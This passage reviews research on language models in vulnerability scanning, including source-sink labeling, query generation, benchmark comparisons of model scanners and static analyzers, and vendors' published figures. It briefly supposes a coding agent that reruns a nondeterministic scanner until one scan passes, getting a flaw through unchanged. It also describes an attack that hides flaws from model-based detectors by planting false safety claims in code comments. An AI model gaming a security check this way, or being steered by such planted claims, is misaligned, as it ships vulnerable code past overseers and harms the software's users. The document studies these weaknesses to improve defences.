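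This method also can't remove false alarms that depend on the application's context, such as a real flow that only administrators can trigger. A model might learn about the restriction from the documentation, but dismissing the alarm would then depend on the model's judgment again.

### Naming sources and sinks

*IRIS* (Li, Dutta and Naik, 2024) uses a language model to fill gaps in CodeQL's library models. Its example is a flaw in cron-utils, a Java library for handling schedules. If a schedule is invalid, the library puts the user's text into an error message and passes that message to a validation function. The function can execute expressions inside the message, so an attacker can run commands on the server. CodeQL misses the flaw because it lacks the necessary library models.

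IRIS works as follows:

1. CodeQL lists the external functions that the project calls and the parameters of its public functions.
2. The model labels them as sources or sinks for one type of flaw.
3. IRIS converts the labels into CodeQL models and runs a query with them.
4. The model reviews each path that CodeQL reports and dismisses those it considers false.

In cron-utils, CodeQL reported eight paths with the new labels. The model dismissed five and kept the vulnerable one.

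On 120 known flaws in Java projects, IRIS with GPT-4 found about twice as many as CodeQL alone:

| Type of flaw | Total | CodeQL | IRIS with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 55 | 22 | 31 |
| Cross-site scripting | 31 | 4 | 13 |
| Code injection | 21 | 0 | 8 |
| Command injection | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| All | 120 | 27 | 55 |

Both kinds of label were necessary. GPT-4's sources with CodeQL's own sinks found 36 flaws, and CodeQL's sources with GPT-4's sinks found 24.

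The effect on false alarms is less clear. In projects where a tool reported something, an average of 85% of the paths IRIS reported with GPT-4 did not pass through the code that the fix changed, compared with 90% for CodeQL. With the six other models, the share was between 90% and 96%. Some of these paths, from either tool, may be real flaws. The researchers examined 50 of IRIS's alerts by hand and judged that 27 showed a potential attack surface. IRIS also found four previously unknown vulnerabilities in current versions of Java projects.

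A later comparison by Wang and colleagues, on 130 known flaws, is less favorable to IRIS. IRIS had higher recall than CodeQL (35% versus 20%) but lower average precision (3.1% versus 5.5%). Averaged over only the flaws that each tool found, precision works out to about 9% for IRIS and 28% for CodeQL, so IRIS reported more unrelated paths alongside the flaws it found.

Lin (2025), in *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis*, measured labeling and filtering separately. Lin's system, AdaTaint, asks a model to label functions from their names, documentation and change history, and takes a majority vote over several prompts. A trained classifier then filters the alerts. The results on two benchmark collections were:

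| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzer alone | 71.3% | 62.1% |
| With inferred sources and sinks | 76.2% | 68.4% |
| With filter | 67.5% | 82.9% |
| With both | 75.4% | 84.3% |

As expected, labeling raised recall, while filtering raised precision but lost some real flaws. But the benchmarks consist mainly of test programs, and the gains in Lin's abstract don't match the table. The abstract gives an 11.2% improvement in recall, whereas the rise from 71.3% to 75.4% is about 6%.

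Better labels also help only with flaws that taint analysis can express. *ARQ* (2026) points out that most types of vulnerability in C and C++ require reasoning about how long memory remains valid or which pointers are aliases, and lists of sources and sinks don't capture this.

### Writing a query for a known flaw

Wang and colleagues' QLCoder gives the model more control than IRIS does. It starts with a public description of a known vulnerability and the patch that fixed it. A coding agent, Claude Code, writes a CodeQL query, and QLCoder runs it on the code from before and after the fix. If the query fails, the agent gets feedback and tries again, up to ten attempts in total.

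One query covers a flaw in local-s3, a file storage server. The server parses XML from a request without disabling a feature that can make it fetch outside resources. The agent's query treats the request body as the source, the XML parser as the sink, and the setting that disables the feature as a sanitizer.

A query succeeds if it meets three conditions:

- it compiles and runs
- in the vulnerable version, at least one reported path passes through the code that the fix changed
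- in the fixed version, no reported path passes through that code

QLCoder succeeded for 94 of 176 vulnerabilities, or 53.4%. Each query took about an hour on average and cost $2.90. On a sample of 20 vulnerabilities, QLCoder succeeded for half, while Claude Code succeeded for 10% with the same feedback but none of QLCoder's tools for looking up documentation and checking syntax.

The third condition rejects queries that flag the code whether or not it is safe. But a successful query can still raise false alarms elsewhere in the project, since the conditions cover only paths through the changed code.

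The criterion also doesn't test whether a query can find new flaws. QLCoder gives the agent the description and the patch, then tests the query on the same project. A query that named one method as the source, one call as the sink and the patch's new line as the sanitizer could succeed without matching any other program. QLCoder's recall of 80% on known flaws therefore isn't comparable to the 20% for CodeQL's general queries, which aren't written for a particular known flaw.

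Some of the queries generalize. The researchers ran one on other projects and found two previously unknown bugs, though they don't give a success rate for such searches. Reusing queries should work best when the same mistake with a library appears in many programs. Language models may well repeat such mistakes, but QLCoder's tests don't measure whether they do.

A team could also keep the query as a regression test, to check whether an AI coding tool brings back an old flaw. But the query may miss the flaw if the tool recreates it in a form that the query's author didn't anticipate. In the A.S.E 2.0 experiment, queries calibrated on known flaws missed model-written versions more than twice as often as the originals.

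### What remains of a guarantee

A sound analyzer's guarantee depends on its list of sources, sinks and sanitizers. If a fallible model writes the list, a clean scan shows only that the program has no flaw of the kinds the list describes.

Wrongly adding a sanitizer is riskier than wrongly adding a source, a sink or a way for taint to spread. A sanitizer removes paths from the analyzer's report, so a wrong one, such as the original `quote` function, can hide a real flaw. The other additions can only add paths, so a mistake there causes false alarms but doesn't hide flaws.

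It is therefore reasonable to let a model add sources and sinks freely but to require independent evidence for any sanitizer it proposes. The additions should supplement the existing labels, not replace them. In the IRIS experiment, replacing CodeQL's sinks with GPT-4's while keeping CodeQL's sources reduced the number of path traversal flaws found from 22 to 10.

Models seem to be least careful with claims that can hide a flaw. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models C and C++ functions and notes from an analyzer, some of them false. False notes that a missing safety check was present lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False notes that an existing check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, apparently because the models looked for the check and found it.

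Prompt instructions didn't reliably fix this. It worked better to have the model verify each note in a separate call and then show it which notes were wrong. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points for one model, but the gain for another was about half as large and not statistically significant.

ZeroFalse could have the same problem, because it annotates steps that might make data safe. Iranmanesh and colleagues describe a URL-decoding step as a potential mitigation, but decoding text does not prevent SQL injection.

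When a model dismisses an alert without a proof, the analyzer's guarantee no longer holds for that alert. A team can keep every alert by using the model's verdicts only to rank them. In the Android test, 38% of the warnings that Codex kept were real bugs, compared with 13% of those it dismissed. Reviewing the kept warnings first saves time, and the 18 real bugs among the dismissed ones can still be found.

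### Can a model judge its own code?

A model that wrote a flaw because of a misunderstanding may dismiss the alert for the same reason. For example, a model that thought the flawed regular expression in the redirect program was safe when writing it could easily accept that expression as grounds for dismissing a correct alert.

A filter's average error rate would then be too low for code that the model wrote itself. Suppose a model dismisses 30% of real alerts on other people's code, and half of the flaws in its own code come from mistaken assumptions that it repeats when reviewing alerts. If it dismisses all the alerts on those flaws and 30% of the rest, it will dismiss 65% in total. The tests of ZeroFalse, Memoir and EVIDENT don't measure this effect, because the models hadn't written the code they judged.

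Research on self-correction gives some reason for concern about letting a model filter the analyzer's alerts. In the studies Liu and Gao review, models generally fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and can make it worse. Self-correction works best when outside feedback is reliable. An analyzer's alerts can provide such feedback, but a model that filters them can overrule them.

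Self-review can still help. In the repair experiments on RiskyPy, DeepSeek's programs were more often secure after it criticized and revised its own code, even without an analyzer. Many flaws are probably oversights that a second look can catch.

Using a different model as the judge should help if the two models make different mistakes, but their mistakes may overlap. Removing comments from the code before the judge sees it also makes sense. A comment such as "input already validated" comes from the model that wrote the code, and judges may accept it without checking. Liu and Gao cite an attack that used false safety claims in comments to hide flaws from model-based detectors. Separating the code from the comments was a better defense than telling the detector to distrust them.

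## Language-model scanners and what coding tools run in practice

A language model can also look for vulnerabilities by reading the code directly, without an analyzer. The errors of static analyzers would be a good reason to switch to model scanners if those raised few false alarms and missed few flaws, but low precision is a much weaker objection to static analysis if model scanners make as many errors.

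### Two tests from 2025

*Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) reports an early test by researchers at Semgrep, which sells a static analyzer and so had a commercial interest in the result. The researchers had Claude Code and Codex search 11 open-source Python web applications, with over 800,000 lines of code in total, for one type of flaw at a time. They checked all 445 findings by hand; 46 of Claude Code's 330 findings (14%) and 21 of Codex's 115 (18%) were correct.

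| Type of flaw | Claude Code, correct findings | Codex, correct findings |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing a login or permission check | 6 of 58 | 5 of 37 |
| Reaching another user's records by changing an ID | 13 of 59 | 0 of 5 |
| Path traversal | 5 of 36 | 8 of 17 |
| SQL injection | 2 of 38 | 0 of 5 |
| Making the server fetch an address the attacker chose | 8 of 65 | 8 of 23 |
| Cross-site scripting | 12 of 74 | 0 of 28 |

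Claude Code was most precise on bugs that let a user access other users' records, which taint analysis handles badly. It was least precise on SQL injection, the standard case for taint analysis. Semgrep attributes this to the models losing track of data as it moved between functions and files.

The 14% and 18% fall within the range of 4% to 42% measured for CodeQL on human-written code. Semgrep did not report how its own analyzer performed on the same applications, and it could not measure recall. Newer models have long since replaced the two it tested, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini.

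Static tools and models did face the same code in a test by Gnieciak and Szandala (2025), in *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools*. It used ten C# projects with 63 flaws and three models that are now outdated too. This table pools the results from all ten projects:

| Tool | Findings | Correct | Precision | Recall | Seconds per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SonarQube | 15 | 13 | 87% | 21% | 30–64 |
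| CodeQL | 26 | 21 | 81% | 33% | 186–213 |
| Snyk Code | 57 | 42 | 74% | 67% | 14–29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74 | 55 | 74% | 87% | 4–18 |
| Mistral Large | 61 | 48 | 79% | 76% | 10–67 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70 | 52 | 74% | 83% | 6–30 |

The models found more flaws than any of the static tools, at about the same precision as Snyk Code. In the paper, CodeQL's precision averages 63%, against 72% to 78% for the models. CodeQL's average is lowered by three projects where its precision is counted as zero, including two where it raised no alerts.

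The projects were small, with at most ten files and about 5,300 characters each, so a whole project fit into one prompt and the model did not have to select which code to examine. Some of the flaws, such as hard-coded passwords and outdated libraries, can be found without data-flow analysis.

The models named the right file but always gave the wrong location within it. Gnieciak and Szandala did not count these wrong locations as errors. The models also reported some up-to-date libraries as outdated, probably because the latest versions were newer than their training data.

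### Newer models

Semgrep published a second benchmark, *3.5x more true positives*, in June 2026. It includes Anthropic's scanning product Claude Security and Semgrep Multimodal, which combines static analysis with a model.

| Scanner | Precision | Recall | Cost per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 with a detailed prompt | 71.4% | 12.6% | $0.77 |
| GPT-5.5 with a detailed prompt | 68.8% | 9.2% | $0.68 |
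| Claude Security, using Opus 4.8 | 63.6% | 12.2% | $72.55 |
| Semgrep Multimodal, using Opus 4.8 | 69.4% | 43.5% | $0.62 |

Precision was around 70%, compared with 14% to 18% nine months earlier. The code and the prompts also changed, so better models may account for only part of the increase.

Recall was still low when the model had to search by itself. Semgrep reports that models can overlook up to 90% of an application's endpoints, the addresses where it accepts requests. Semgrep Multimodal uses static analysis to list the endpoints and sinks, then asks the model about one location at a time. This more than tripled recall with the same model.

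However, Semgrep chose the projects, and its own researchers compiled the list of real flaws. The comparison also doesn't include an ordinary static analyzer.

Another vendor's benchmark gives a very different recall for the same model. *RealVuln* (2026) introduced a set of 26 code repositories for testing scanners. Hasan's post *We benchmarked 24 SAST tools on ~700 real vulnerabilities* gives later results. Opus 4.8 found 52% of the flaws and GPT-5.5 found 58%, while Semgrep found 19%, Snyk 17% and SonarQube 6%. The company behind the benchmark ranked its own scanner first, at 95%.

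Opus 4.8's recall was 12.6% on one benchmark and 52% on the other, and each vendor's own product ranked first. Neither figure is a safe estimate of its recall on a different codebase. The gap between models and static tools in Hasan's results is large, but a scanner can raise its recall simply by reporting more findings.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tests more recent models on 265 pairs of code changes, each with a vulnerable version and a fixed one:

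| Scanner | Findings per vulnerable version | Findings per fixed version | Fixed versions with a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 85.3% |
| GPT-6 sol | 3.1 | 2.7 | 82.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 97.4% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 1.7 | 1.2 | 59.6% |
| Codex Security | 1.2 | 0.9 | 54.3% |

Opus 5.5 reported at least one finding in 85% of the fixed versions, so a gate that blocked every change with a finding would have stopped them. Some of those findings may be real flaws, since the researchers compared each scan with only one known flaw and did not measure precision. None of the findings on the fixed versions counted as reporting the repaired flaw. In the earlier Java comparison, by contrast, every static tool still reported some flaws after they were fixed.

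Codex Security's reports were shorter, but it missed 31 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol found in a direct review, and it reported nothing for 21 of them.

### OpenAI's case against starting from static alerts

Codex Security, OpenAI's scanning agent, searches a code repository for vulnerabilities, tests what it finds and proposes fixes. It does not begin with a static analyzer's alerts. OpenAI explains this choice in *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026), arguing that the hardest vulnerabilities usually aren't data-flow problems. The route from source to sink may be obvious, but it is hard to determine whether a check along the way still protects the program after later steps have changed the data.

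OpenAI's example is a web application that receives an address, validates it with a regular expression, decodes it and redirects the visitor there. In Python, with the Flask web framework, it could look like this:

```
 1  url = request.json["redirect_url"]
 2  if not re.fullmatch(r"https://[^/?#\\]+\.example\.com(/.*)?", url):
 3      abort(400)
 4  url = unquote(url)
 5  return redirect(url)
```

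Line 2 accepts only sites whose names end in `.example.com`, with no slash before it. An attacker can send `https://evil.test%2F.example.com`. The regular expression treats `%2F`, an encoded slash, as three ordinary characters and accepts the address. Line 4 then decodes it to `https://evil.test/.example.com`, which takes the visitor to `evil.test`. Moving line 4 above line 2 fixes the flaw, because the check then rejects the slash.

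A taint analyzer finds a path from the request to the redirect in both the vulnerable and the fixed program. It flags both unless it treats the regular expression as a sanitizer, in which case it flags neither.

An analyzer could catch the flaw above by keeping a separate "checked" mark on the data and removing it whenever the program decodes the data. This would also raise false alarms where the check still holds after decoding, such as a check that allows only letters and digits. Other ways of changing the data would need their own rules.

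Similar flaws occur in real software. In CVE-2024-29041, malformed addresses could get past common allowlists in applications built with Express, a JavaScript web framework, because of how Express encoded the redirect address and how browsers then interpreted it. GPT-4o's redirect program, with its mistake about the @ sign, also had a visible route and a check that didn't work.

Codex Security tries to break such checks. It can extract the lines that validate and decode an address, then run them on many generated inputs. It can also use a constraint solver to search for an input that passes the check and still leads to the wrong site. Where possible, it runs the complete attack in an isolated environment.

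OpenAI gives three reasons for not starting with a static report:

- The agent may concentrate on the places the analyzer has already examined and miss other types of flaw.
- The report contains assumptions about which checks work and whom the program trusts, so the agent may only confirm or dismiss alerts when it should be investigating.
- It becomes hard to tell which flaws the agent found itself, which makes the agent harder to evaluate and improve.

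The first reason applies to a list of alerts, but not necessarily to other uses of static analysis. Semgrep Multimodal, for example, gives the model a list of places to examine, which widens the search.

Experiments by Liu and Gao partly support the second. In a preliminary test, a model was given 30 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable version and a fixed one, and classified both correctly in 10 pairs. With facts from an analyzer, it got 11 pairs right. When the researchers turned those facts into a checklist, the model got only 5 or 6 right, because it classified more functions as safe after working through the list. The test was small, and false alarms did little harm in the main experiment. A static report consists mostly of alarms, so it may mislead an agent less than OpenAI fears.

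The third reason matters more to OpenAI than to its customers, who mainly care how many flaws the product finds. OpenAI's argument is plausible, but the company doesn't report a test of Codex Security with and without a static-analysis report.

OpenAI also says static tools are "still very important" and recommends them for enforcing coding standards, catching straightforward source-to-sink flows, and detecting known patterns at scale. Codex Security also looks for source-to-sink paths, according to OpenAI's *Run a Codex Security scan*, but it uses a model to find them.

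### Repeatability

A static analyzer normally raises the same alerts each time it scans the same code with the same rules, while a language model's findings can change from one scan to the next. In Semgrep's 2025 test, three identical scans of one application produced 3, 6 and 11 findings, which only partly overlapped.

Newer tests also found that models' results vary between runs. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results over three runs, although Gemini came close. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compares models' findings with alerts from Snyk Code, a commercial static analyzer. Of the model findings that matched a Snyk Code alert, 85% appeared in all five identical scans, compared with only 14% of the other findings. The lower figure doesn't prove that those other findings were false, since they could include real flaws that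 Snyk Code missed.

*The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a system that selects suspicious places in code and then has a language model judge them. In ten runs on Pillow, a Python image library, the system selected the same places every time, but the model's verdicts varied. In 97.6% of cases where one run omitted a finding that another had reported, the model had called it a false alarm. A typical run reported one of the five flaws that the researchers tracked, while the ten runs together reported four.

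When a scanner's results vary between runs, repeated scans can catch more flaws or let more through, depending on how people use the results. If a scanner detects a particular flaw in half of its runs, independently each time, a team that runs it three times and investigates every finding has an 87.5% chance of catching the flaw. But a coding agent that needs only one clean scan and can try three times has the same chance of getting the flaw through without changing the code.

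A language-model scanner may also stop reporting a flaw that is still in the code. Semgrep notes that tracking systems often treat a missing alert as a fix, so they open a duplicate report when a later scan finds the flaw again. With a static analyzer and unchanged rules, an alert normally disappears because somebody edited the code, although the edit may only have hidden the flaw.

### Cost and coverage

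In Semgrep's 2025 test, running Claude Code on all 11 applications cost $114, or about $2.50 per real flaw found. But reviewers had to reject 284 false findings. At 15 minutes each, that would take 71 hours and cost far more than the model.

In the 2026 benchmark, Claude Security cost about 94 times as much per real flaw found as the same model with a detailed prompt, for almost the same recall. How a product uses its model can therefore affect the price more than which model it uses. Large scans can also take a lot of computing power, even with a small model. One of the ten Pillow runs used 731 million tokens with gpt-5-mini.

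Static analyzers use no tokens, but they can be slow. CodeQL took over three minutes on each of the tiny C# projects, while GPT-4.1 took at most 18 seconds.

Models can read languages that have no static analyzer, and they can infer from the rest of an application that a permission check is missing. Static analyzers cover fewer languages and types of flaw, but they examine all of the code they can parse. A model may skip most of a large project without making that clear, which is one reason to use static analysis to select the code it reads.

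### What GitHub, OpenAI and Anthropic run

Since October 2025, GitHub has by default run CodeQL, its static analysis tool, on code written by its Copilot coding agent, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025). Other tools look for leaked passwords and vulnerable dependencies, and a model reviews the code. If these checks find problems, the agent tries to fix them before it finishes the pull request.

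In June 2026 GitHub extended the security checks to other companies' agents, including Claude and Codex (GitHub, *Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). Code that Codex writes on GitHub therefore goes through CodeQL by default, even though OpenAI's own scanner doesn't start from static alerts.

The checks are free, but administrators can turn them off. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026) gives slow CodeQL scans as a possible reason.

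By default, this process tries to repair problems but does not block a merge. GitHub says only that the agent "attempts" to resolve problems, and human reviewers decide whether to accept the result. A project's own required checks still apply to the agent's pull requests, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*. A team can therefore require a successful CodeQL check before anyone merges the code.

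Findings from GitHub's model-based scanner are advisory and cannot block a merge. The scanner covers languages and frameworks that CodeQL doesn't, such as PHP and shell scripts, according to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests*. GitHub charges for the scans by usage, and they stop when a team's budget runs out.

OpenAI and Anthropic sell scanners that teams can run on any code, whether people or agents wrote it. In OpenAI's Codex Security, a person accepts or dismisses each finding before asking for a fix. Anthropic's *Claude Security* describes a similar process, in which Claude rechecks its findings, rates its confidence in them and proposes patches for a person to approve.

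### Vendors' figures

The vendors publish few figures about these checks. GitHub says its checks on agent-written code have prevented "hundreds" of potential leaks and vulnerabilities since October 2025, but it doesn't give the number of scans, false alarms, dismissed alerts or failed repairs. If the checks stopped 300 real flaws, that could be nearly all of 310 flaws in the code or only a tenth of 3,000.

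GitHub tests Copilot Autofix, which proposes repairs for CodeQL alerts, on more than 2,300 alerts from public projects. GitHub applies each repair, scans the code again and runs the project's tests. It also spot-checks many of the successful repairs. GitHub says "many" of the repairs worked without edits but doesn't give a percentage, and it warns that some repairs leave the flaw in place.

GitHub reports that its model-based detections produced over 170,000 findings in 30 days of internal testing, and that more than 80% of developer feedback was positive. That feedback doesn't measure precision, because a developer may approve of a convincing false alarm.

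OpenAI reports that Codex Security scanned more than 1.2 million commits (saved code changes) in 30 days and found 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity problems, or fewer than one per 100 commits. OpenAI also says that the false-positive rate fell by more than half during testing, which could mean a fall from 80% to under 40% or from 10% to under 5%.

Anthropic's figures are more informative because outside experts checked some of the findings. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes using Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% of the assessed findings to be valid and 62.4% to be high or critical.

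Later records raise some doubts about these results. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), written for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, Garrity examined Anthropic's public list of disclosures. The list had 202 fixed findings and 245 withdrawn ones. Anthropic had also sent some projects unchecked reports at their request, so the withdrawals don't directly contradict the 90.6% figure. But among findings rated by both Claude and the projects' maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Anthropic has not released enough detail to settle the matter, a criticism also made in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026).

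Public records suggest that older checks missed many flaws. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on models and vulnerabilities, the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026. Reports of severe flaws at least a decade old in widely used code became several times more common. Static analyzers had probably scanned some of that code for years.

None of these figures measures how many flaws remain in agent-written code that has passed a check. To estimate this, a vendor could pay experts to audit 300 passed changes chosen at random. If the experts found flaws in 15, the estimated share of passed changes with flaws would be about 5%, plus or minus 2.5 percentage points. None of the vendors' reports described here includes such an audit.
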